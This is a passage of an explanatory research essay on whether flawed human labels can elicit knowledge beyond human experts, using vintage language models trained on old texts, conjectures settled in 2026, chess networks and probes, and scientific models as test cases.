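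Stronger models may also help. The probes on Alice and Bob improved with more capable models, and Wen and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, ICM came closer to the results obtained with correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama than with the 8-billion-parameter one. The tests with a professor's opinion and with LIAR used only the smaller model, so their results may understate how well these methods work on current systems. But a stronger model should also represent other people's beliefs better, and the early results on TruthfulQA show that more capable models can imitate human errors more often. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

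The most promising solution is to use a few trusted labels. The easy labels in *Three Concrete Challenges* were about the sizes of numbers, which have little to do with politics. A few dozen carefully checked political statements, including true and false ones from each side, would probably rule out political leaning much more effectively. Researchers could also use corrected misconceptions to show the model that they don't want the popular answer.

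Researchers cannot use corrected misconceptions to tell whether a method elicits the truth or the opinion of today's best-informed experts, because those experts supply the corrections. They need questions that the experts in the model's training text got wrong, which they could get by training a model only on texts written before a discovery.

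## Models trained on old texts, and conjectures settled after training

If a model has read nothing written after 1930, nearly all its training text favors the wrong answer on many scientific questions that researchers have since settled. Whoever scores the test knows the right answer. Mathematics has similar questions for ordinary models. AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026, and a model that finished training before a conjecture was settled could have read only what mathematicians expected the answer to be.

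### Models from the past

In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans proposed training models on text from before a chosen date. For example, a model trained on text up to 2019 could forecast the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. They could also test whether a model trained on text up to 1989 can reinvent the web. Evans also suggested measuring how surprising an idea is to a model when the idea first appeared just after the model's training text ends.

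Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper than training one on old texts, but it often fails. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 a pretend cut-off date and asked whether later events had occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a simple instruction and 90% with their best prompt. The instruction worked less well when later events mattered only indirectly. On such questions, GPT-4o succeeded 50% of the time with the simple instruction and 66% with the best prompt. A modern model told to judge a geological theory as of 1930 could therefore still draw on what it has read about plate tectonics.

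Talkie, with 13 billion parameters, is the largest vintage model described so far. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Anyone can download both models from the talkie-lm page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

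TypewriterLM is smaller and its training text ends earlier. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Most of this text dates from the nineteenth century, so the model probably reflects that century's opinions more than those of 1913.

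### What researchers have measured

Both teams measured how surprising their models found descriptions of historical events:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the text. In ordinary English text, each character is one byte, so a 100-character description with a surprise of 1.5 bits per byte has a total surprise of 150 bits. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found a similar rise in three vintage models on events from Wikipedia's timelines. Llama 3.1, whose training data presumably covered all the events, did not show this rise.

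These results confirm that the models have mostly not read about later events. They are weak evidence about whether a model can anticipate any of those events, because new names and unfamiliar words also make a description more surprising.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events and say when they happened. In this table, the main figures count answers with the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The figures in brackets also count answers with a wrong or missing year.

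| Model | Text ends | Events before that date recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM (best chat version) | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 (3.29 billion parameters) | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

Recall of later events is a sign of leakage. The models recalled reassuringly few, but this is partly because they recall poorly overall. On the more lenient count, TypewriterLM recalled about seven of 1,168 later events. It recalled only a fifth of the earlier ones, so if leaked events were equally hard to recall, about 35 would have leaked.

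Some leaks come from library catalogs, which may list a journal under the year it began. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a volume misdated this way. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned some details of World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked Talkie whether a second world war was coming, it said no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away," though it added that Europe still contained "inflammable materials". Talkie had picked up some information about the war, yet it answered as an optimistic writer of 1930 might have, which is how a human simulator would behave. But this was one answer from a chat model trained on old etiquette books and encyclopedias, and the leaked details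 may have been too sparse to affect the answer.

No published study seems to have trained a vintage model on flawed labels, or tested whether one favors scientific claims that researchers later confirmed.

### Labels from 1930

Continental drift is the obvious claim to start with. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. According to *Abrupt global events in the Earth's history*, nearly all earth scientists firmly opposed the idea for 50 years. Opinion began to change in 1963, when Lawrence Morley and, independently, Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews linked sea-floor spreading to reversals of the Earth's magnetic field.

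A weak-to-strong test would need many such claims:

1. Historians of science collect claims that specialists had a view on in 1930 and that later research has settled. They label each one "true" or "false" as most specialists of the time would have done.
2. Researchers fine-tune Talkie on some of the claims with these labels, most of which are right. They would do best to start from the version without chat training, because Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to train the chat version.
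3. They ask Talkie about the remaining claims, including continental drift, and look at where it departs from the 1930 consensus.

The key measure is how often the student is right when it departs from the consensus. Suppose the consensus of 1930 was right about 900 of 1,000 test claims, and the student departs from it on 60. If the departures had nothing to do with the truth, about 6 of them would fall on the 100 claims that the consensus got wrong. If 40 did, the student would have corrected 40 errors and introduced 20 new ones. Its accuracy would rise only from 90% to 92%, but so many corrections would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

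A student could correctly depart from the consensus without any insight into geology. Specialists are more often wrong about questions they argue over, and a model can learn from its training texts which questions were disputed. If it departed from the consensus on those questions, it would be right more often than chance. The test therefore needs claims that had a similar minority of defenders in 1930 and turned out to be false, such as the inheritance of acquired characteristics. A student that had learned only that people disagreed would side with the minority as often on these false claims as on the true ones.

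Drift also had defenders in print, so a model that accepted it would still fit the mild form of the pessimistic reading. Claims that almost nobody defended would be more informative. One candidate is the claim that genes consist of DNA, using texts from a time when most biologists who had a view favored protein.

Textbooks and review articles would be a better source than Talkie itself for labels of what the consensus was. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* argues that these models reflect the texts that happen to survive and cannot stand in for past minds or populations. The survival of some texts and not others could also give the model an unfair advantage. Evans points out that people preserve what they later care about, which he calls a "shadow of the future" on old data. If libraries kept the works of Wegener's side more carefully, Talkie has read a sample more favorable to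 Wegener than a geologist of 1930 did.

### When the evidence came later

If Talkie classifies continental drift as false, it may be copying its labels, or its training texts may not give good reason to believe in drift. Failed elicitation is therefore very hard to tell from ignorance in this case. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) notes that Wegener could not offer a plausible mechanism, and that further evidence, from the magnetism of rocks, began to appear only in the mid-1950s. A fair-minded reader of everything published by 1930 might have given drift a probability well below 50%.

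It would be fairer to test models on claims whose evidence was already in print. Special relativity is a good example, because Einstein worked it out in 1905 without new experiments. The training text of *GPT-1905*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but stops just before Einstein's paper. Researchers could train the model on the physics of the day and ask it whether light needs a medium to travel through. Levine and colleagues mention a harder version from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

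Current vintage models are probably too weak for such questions. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, Talkie answered 35.6% correctly and TypewriterLM 27.9%, when guessing would give about 25%. The questions are modern, which partly explains the low scores, but Talkie also does poorly on knowledge of the past. Its chat version scored 22.6 for knowledge on *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent earlier periods, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie was much better at sounding like its period.

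Talkie's successes beyond its training text are also modest. When Levine and colleagues gave vintage models a few example computer programs and asked for new ones, every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. Talkie, for instance, turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. No text before 1931 contained a Python program, so Talkie did something that was not in its training text, but the task was much simpler than judging a disputed theory.

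### What the modern twin adds

The modern twin's training data includes many texts about plate tectonics. If researchers fine-tuned it on the same labels from 1930 and it then rejected continental drift, the labels would have overridden knowledge that is standard in geology textbooks. A similar failure by Talkie would then not show a problem specific to knowledge that people lacked. If the twin accepted drift and Talkie did not, the method would at least work for a model of this size when people had already written down the answer.

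To tell whether Talkie has the knowledge, researchers need a strong ceiling as well as the twin. The strong ceiling is a copy of Talkie fine-tuned on today's verdicts about other claims. The combinations below apply to claims that the 1930 consensus got wrong.

| Twin with 1930 labels | Talkie with 1930 labels | Talkie with today's verdicts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the errors | Corrects them | Corrects them | The labels elicited conclusions that most experts rejected, unless later text leaked. |
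| Corrects the errors | Repeats them | Corrects them | Talkie has the knowledge, but the 1930 labels do not elicit it. This is what pessimists expect. |
| Corrects the errors | Repeats them | Repeats them | Talkie probably lacks the evidence, so the result favors neither reading. |
| Repeats the errors | Repeats them | Corrects or repeats them | The method fails at this scale even for textbook knowledge. |

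At present the third row seems the most likely outcome.

The two models also differ in more than their cut-off dates. The modern twin scored higher on standard benchmarks, and leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed only about half the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the subject matter of the old texts and errors in scanning them explain some of the rest. In their tests, a model trained on text from ordinary scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study how people see the past in *Time Machine Experiments*, and they warn that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cut-off date. Researchers could remove one of these differences by adding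 similar scanning errors to the twin's training text.

Better vintage models may be possible. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Evans thinks a top model might need 50 trillion words, and suggests having a weaker vintage model rewrite the surviving texts to produce more. A later cut-off date would also help, because most of the best scientific text from recent decades survives in digital form. Other groups have already trained small models for each year from 2000 to 2024. But with a later date, researchers have had time to discover fewer scientific errors.

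### Conjectures settled in 2026

Mathematical conjectures avoid part of this difficulty. Whether a conjecture is true depends only on definitions that the model has already read, so settling it requires no evidence from later experiments. Researchers can also use ordinary models, which are far more capable than Talkie, as long as the models' training ended before the result appeared.

| Conjecture | What it claims | What happened in 2026 |
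|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The important zeros of a certain function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, all lie on one line. | Proved in November |
| VP ≠ VNP | No short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix. | Proved in November |
| Unit distance conjecture | Among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than *n*. | Disproved in May |
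| Jacobian conjecture | A polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. | Disproved in July, for three or more dimensions |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | A fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. | Disproved in November |

A model that follows expert opinion should be right about the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP and wrong about any of the others that experts believed. A model that always contradicts the experts would do the reverse, so the test needs both conjectures that experts judged correctly and conjectures they got wrong.

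Suppose a model gives each of the five claims a 90% chance of being true. Its Brier score would be (2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/5 = 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 50% every time.

### What mathematicians expected

Most number theorists expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true, and computers had checked it for trillions of zeros. Most complexity theorists expected VP and VNP to differ. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains that they had treated this problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve.

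Opinion on the three false conjectures is harder to establish. Most mathematicians seem to have expected the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946, to be true. Opinion on the other two is less clear. Mathematicians had published many faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, which suggests that a good number believed it, but others had doubts. The original Hirsch conjecture turned out to be false in 2010, so specialists had reason to be wary of the weaker polynomial version. If experts were evenly divided, a correct answer from a model would not go against any consensus. Someone should check surveys and lecture notes from before 2026, because people's memories of what they expected will now be unreliable.

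The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after the Jacobian result. Asked whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before someone found a counterexample, Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. That version of Claude had evidently not seen the result, so it would be a suitable subject for the test.

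The exchange also suggests that researchers could ask a model how likely each claim is to be true and what share of mathematicians would have called it true in 2025. The second answer shows how the model would answer the first question if it were simulating experts. If its own probability were clearly lower than that share for the false conjectures and about the same for the true ones, the model would have information beyond expert opinion. No published study appears to have tried this.

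To test weak supervision, researchers would fine-tune a student model on mathematicians' guesses about other open problems, then see whether it repeated their errors on the problems that AI has since settled. Asking a model directly, without this fine-tuning, would not test weak supervision.

In either case, the researchers should state each claim without its name and phrase half of the claims in the negative. Otherwise, the model can infer from the word "conjecture" that somebody expected the claim to be true, and the name "VP ≠ VNP" contains the answer. They should also give the dimension for the Jacobian conjecture, since it may still be true in two dimensions, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* points out.

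### Too few famous conjectures

Five claims are too few for a firm result. A model that tossed a coin for each would get all five right about 3% of the time, so if many models are tested, one may do so by luck. With 20 claims that experts had wrongly believed, a model that guessed the same way would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

There may already be enough refuted conjectures for this test. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 78 counterexamples among them, and some of the other proofs may also refute a general claim. About 42% of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs by computer. If that share also holds for the counterexamples, about 33 of them have a complete Lean proof.

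Not all of these would be useful, since nobody had a firm view on many open problems. But a few results clearly went against expectation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mentions a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, whose running time grows in proportion to $n\,(\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. Many computer scientists had thought that $n \log n$ was the limit. The improvement has no practical value, but that widely held belief can now be used as a test question.

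OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and settled 372, so a test that uses those 372 would include only problems within reach of a strong AI system in 2026. A slightly older model is more likely to do well on them than on problems that nobody has solved.

### Old belief or new reasoning

A model might also answer correctly because it worked out the solution during the test. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for instance, is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere but which, as Fortune (2026) describes it, sends three different starting points to the same destination. Finding such a map is very hard, but checking one takes only routine algebra. A model that found one could verify that the conjecture was false, with little need to rely on mathematicians' opinions.

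That would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence about elicitation, because people could check the counterexample for themselves.

The amount of computation helps separate the two possibilities. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens of reasoning. A model that must answer with a single probability, without reasoning first, cannot do anything comparable. If it still gave low probabilities to the false conjectures, it would be relying on something it had learned in training, perhaps a sense of which kinds of claim tend to fail in high dimensions. Researchers could then let it reason longer and see how much its answers changed. Even the quick answers might not come from human text, because developers also train models on mathematics through reinforcement learning.

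A wrong answer would be hard to interpret, as it was for continental drift, because a sensible judge might have given all five claims a high probability before the proofs and counterexamples appeared. Training a copy of the model on the outcomes of other conjectures would show whether the original could have done better.

The safest version of the test would use problems that are still open. Researchers could record the predictions of several models and a panel of mathematicians now, and score them as the answers arrive. That would rule out leakage and establish what experts believed beforehand. They might not have to wait long, since *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. The Jacobian conjecture in two dimensions would be a good problem to include.

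## Superhuman systems in narrow domains

Chess programs have outplayed the best human players since the late 1990s, and some learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random parameters and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, so pretraining leakage cannot explain its skill. The OpenAI experiment with chess puzzles cannot rule out leakage, because its students were language models pretrained on data that included records of strong human play.

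Researchers have found familiar human concepts inside chess networks, and also concepts that people seem to lack. But testing weak-to-strong generalization requires checking whether human labels can bring out correct answers where people are wrong, which neither finding shows. Chess is well suited to this test because computers have worked out the exact result of every position with only a few pieces.

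### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results of the games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players use. They took positions from 100,000 human games and had a program calculate the value of each concept in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as the safety of the king, came from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. For each concept they trained a linear probe on the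 network's activations:

$$g(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations at one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns. A penalty on large weights limits the probe to a small part of the network. The researchers trained most probes on about 100,000 positions and tested them on other positions.

If a concept is easy to calculate from the board, a probe could succeed even when the network has learned nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw board, on a network with random parameters, and on random labels. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or the untrained network, and became much easier after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that from the tenth layer on, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's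 overall score.

AlphaZero arrived at something close to human concepts without any human to copy, which supports the hypothesis of natural abstractions. This also makes it more plausible that people's labels could pick out a concept in a system that learned alone. But a probe shows only a correlation, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the network may represent something that tends to accompany the human concept instead of the concept itself.

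The match also gets worse in places as the network gets stronger. Stockfish's assessment of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero during training and then harder again. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across the layers of another network, which plays at grandmaster level, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Probes read concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones. Anyone who trains a probe on human labels should therefore try several layers, since the concepts may be harder to read from the last one.

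### A probe that departed from its labels

One of McGrath and colleagues' results looks like a small, accidental case of weak-to-strong generalization. Stockfish's evaluation function scores a position as it stands and leaves captures to the engine's search. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, the function scores one side as a queen down, even though that side is about to recapture.

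The probe for Stockfish's overall score learned from labels with this flaw. The researchers examined its largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen. The probe had apparently picked up information from AlphaZero about upcoming moves, even though its labels didn't include it.

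The 12 positions are weak evidence for the optimistic reading. McGrath and colleagues explain them by differences in how the two engines search, and did not check whether the probe's scores were closer to the truth. Such positions are also rare, so the flawed labels had little influence on the probe. A proper test would be easy to run. Researchers could collect thousands of positions in which Stockfish's quick score disagrees with the result of a deep search, and see which of the two the probe's scores resemble. Programmers built Stockfish 8's evaluation function largely from human chess knowledge, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a human judge.

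### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess knowledge that people do not have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find candidates, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected:

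$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen and the rejected line. The vector $v$ must score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one throughout. Minimizing $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, makes most entries zero. If one activation is 3 all along the chosen line and 1 all along the rejected one, a vector with weight on that activation alone is enough. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so in practice the two scores have to differ by some margin.)

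The method uses no human labels. To favor advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then applied two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept and tested it on new ones. As a control, they trained the same version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
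- **Is it missing from human games?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for grandmasters' games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. Passing the second filter does not quite show that people lack a concept, because players may know an idea but rarely get to use it. Schut and colleagues say the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle made a natural developing move instead.

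Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
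| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The published table gives 15 as the last total, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 16.) Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 46%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, got worse on two and stayed level on three.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With gains on eight concepts, losses on two and no change on three, all in whole puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.3. The improvement is probably real, but less certain than the paper suggests. No comparison group studied ordinary positions, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves. The study also counted a solution as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero chose.

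For optimists, the study is good evidence that a system can hold useful knowledge that the best human experts lack, in a form simple enough to extract and teach. The forum post *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the study to Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should keep working on superhuman systems. But the study's method depends on AlphaZero's search, which had already ranked lines of play from better to worse. A language model has no comparable built-in ranking of true statements above false ones.

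The grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero, whereas in weak supervision the model learns from people. Nobody doubted that AlphaZero would play the best moves it could find, but pessimists worry about a model that could answer better than a person and still answers as a person would. The researchers came closest to using human labels when they checked their method on positions where they already knew a concept was present. They report that it found good concept vectors without much data. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to elicit knowledge with few labels, but the labels were correct, so the check didn't show whether the method would work with a weak supervisor's errors.

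### Reading a network's next move

A third group studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the program's search to find out whether its neural network considers future moves or just recognizes patterns on the current board. Without search, the network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

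The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the activations for a single square from the changed board into the run on the original, and measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct move.

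The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Interfering with the activations for that square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the square where the first move lands and the one the researchers had changed. A probe could also predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned.

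*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these results. The network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible lines, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

These studies show that a network can contain an answer it doesn't output, in this case a later move. But Jenner and colleagues trained their probe on the correct continuations, and only on puzzles Leela had solved, so its 92% accuracy is a kind of strong ceiling. Researchers could run a weak-to-strong version of the experiment by training the probe on the weaker network's expected continuations, many of them wrong, in ordinary puzzles and then testing it on the 22,500 hard ones.

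Puzzles that Leela gets wrong might be even more useful. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the solution partway through its computation and then settles on a different move. The paper's explanation, given in its subtitle, is that "learned priors override look-ahead". If that is right, a network can work out the correct answer and still give a wrong one even when no human opinion is involved. Simple habits from training may therefore be enough to cause failures that pessimists usually attribute to human simulation.

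### Two bishops against a knight

Chess endgames offer the clearest test, because people long held firm views about them, some of which were wrong. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a few given pieces, along with its result under perfect play. A computer builds the tablebase by working backwards from finished games, so the results are exact.

The best-known correction concerns the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, with no other pieces except the kings. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the side with the knight seems able to draw. They gave no analysis, according to *A Prophecy Fulfilled* in EG, a magazine on endgame studies, but theorists still treated the ending as a draw if the defender could reach that position. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories solved the ending by computer and found that the bishops generally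 win.

NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on the code of the chess engine Stockfish, says that the win can take up to 66 moves, and takes 45 from the famous position. It also says that in 1981 the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed that position as unresolved but "probably a draw". Expert opinion was therefore still wrong when the computer settled the matter, but no longer completely certain.

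A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero learned chess with this rule, so the longest of these wins are draws in the version it learned. The test should use only positions that the bishops can win before the rule applies, which still include the famous position.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, so researchers would have to use Leela or a similar network. They should choose a version that developers trained without tablebase results, so that a correct answer reflects something the network worked out. The test would have four steps:

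1. **Human verdicts.** Collect what textbooks from before 1983 said about many endings with few pieces. Label positions from each ending "won" or "drawn" accordingly. Most of the labels will be right.
2. **Student.** Leave the network's parameters unchanged and train a probe on these labels, without any positions from the ending with two bishops against a knight.
3. **Strong ceiling.** Train a second probe on tablebase results, including some from this ending.
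4. **Imitator.** Train a third probe on the human verdicts, but give it only a count of the pieces on each side.

The imitator, a probe that has learned the textbook rule, should misjudge the ending of two bishops against a knight. Traditional theory says that without pawns, a player generally needs to be about a rook ahead to win. A rook usually counts as five points and a bishop or knight as three, so two bishops are only three points ahead of a knight. The imitator will therefore label these positions "drawn", while a probe that reads the network's own assessment should often label them "won".

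The researchers would then test all three probes on new positions from this ending. These figures are invented:

| Probe | Correct on drawn positions | Correct on won positions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 100% | 0% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 90% |
| Student, if labels elicit the network's knowledge | 88% | 80% |
| Student, if it learns the textbook rule | 98% | 5% |

On the won positions, where theory was wrong, the student recovers 89% of the gap between the imitator and the ceiling in the first case and 6% in the second. The drawn positions would reveal a probe that classifies every position as a win.

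In a harder version, the student's training would include this ending, with every position labeled "drawn" according to the old verdict. McGrath and colleagues found that probes can read the number of pieces from any layer, so the student could easily learn to answer "drawn" whenever it detects two bishops against a knight. This version is more realistic because real supervisors don't know which of their labels to leave out. If the student did well in the first version and badly in the second, the labels would be useful for answering questions nobody had judged, but not for correcting judgments people had already made.

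The ceiling could be low, because a network trained like AlphaZero might never have learned an ending this rare. In AlphaZero's training, players could resign in 80% of games once their expected score fell to 5% or less, and few games of any kind reach such an ending. This would be easy to check, since a probe takes little computation to train and tablebases supply as many correct labels as needed.

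However, thousands of positions from one ending may all reflect the same human mistake, so a large number of positions is weaker evidence than it seems. Tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces and have overturned several other human verdicts. For example, a queen with two pawns on the g- and h-files usually cannot beat a lone queen if the defending king is well placed. Researchers should run the test on as many misjudged endings as they can find and count how many of the old verdicts the student reverses.

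### Scientific models that see what experts cannot

Some scientific models also detect things that specialists miss, and outside facts can confirm their answers. In 2018, researchers at Google reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had no known way of doing. Medical records confirmed the network's answers, but they had also supplied the correct labels it was trained on. Eye doctors' guesses could not have replaced those labels because they were no better than chance.

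A more recent case resembles the work with the grandmasters. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente, can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. According to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, it learned from 1.9 trillion tokens of data on DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, investigated how Pleiades detects the disease.

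According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, the answer was mostly the length of the fragments. Goodfire built a simple classifier on this basis and tested it on a separate group of patients, where it generalized better than previously reported kinds of biomarker. This is the company's own account, but the test is stronger than the chess study in one way, because it checked the classifier against the patients' condition, whereas Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

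Like the chess study, it shows people learning something from a model. It doesn't show whether flawed human labels can elicit correct answers, but medicine could provide a test. Doctors sometimes misdiagnose Alzheimer's in living patients, and examining the brain after death can reveal the mistake. Researchers could train one copy of a model like Pleiades on the doctors' diagnoses and another on the post-mortem results, then compare the two on patients the doctors had misdiagnosed. If the first copy corrected many of those diagnoses, it would have learned about the disease from labels that were sometimes wrong.

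### How much would carry over to language models

Success on any of the chess tests might not carry over to language models. A chess network has no language and no ready-made human simulator, so imitation saliency is low from the start. Jenner and colleagues likewise say their own results allow no immediate conclusions about large language models.

AlphaZero is trained to predict who will win, which is also what the tablebase test is about. The correct answer is therefore bound to be prominent in the network, and the network's own output already estimates it. But a language model is pretrained to predict text, whether or not the text is true. A fairer comparison would test the chess network on something it never had to predict, such as whether a player could win if the 50-move rule did not exist.

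Because of these advantages, failure would be more informative than success. If the strong ceiling were high and the student still followed the old textbooks, human labels would have passed on a human mistake to a system that was capable of avoiding it and had no model of people to fall back on. Optimists would then have to explain why human labels should work on a language model, which can copy people more easily.

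Researchers could also remove the main difference by training a chess network on a task where modeling people helps. Others have already built networks that predict the moves of human players at different skill levels. A single network could learn both to find the best move and to predict what a player with a given rating would do. The researchers would train several versions with different proportions of the two tasks, then run the endgame test on each.

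If the students corrected fewer old verdicts as the networks got better at predicting people, that would be direct evidence of the problem pessimists describe. If the number of corrections stayed the same, even with networks that predicted human players very well, pessimists would lose their main reason for discounting the chess results.

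## Capabilities learned through reinforcement learning

AlphaZero learned chess through reinforcement learning alone. Language models are pretrained on human text before reinforcement learning, so their skills can come from either stage. People usually have words for the skills a model learns from human text, but reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns a reward. If a program checks only the final answer to a math problem, training will favor any method that produces that answer, including one no mathematician would recognize.

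Burns and colleagues suggest that one reason elicitation may get harder is that a model may acquire superhuman abilities, for instance through reinforcement learning, without ever having seen anyone display them. They offer this only as an intuition.

The concern matters for language models only if reinforcement learning gives them abilities that pretraining did not. Researchers have disagreed about that since 2025.

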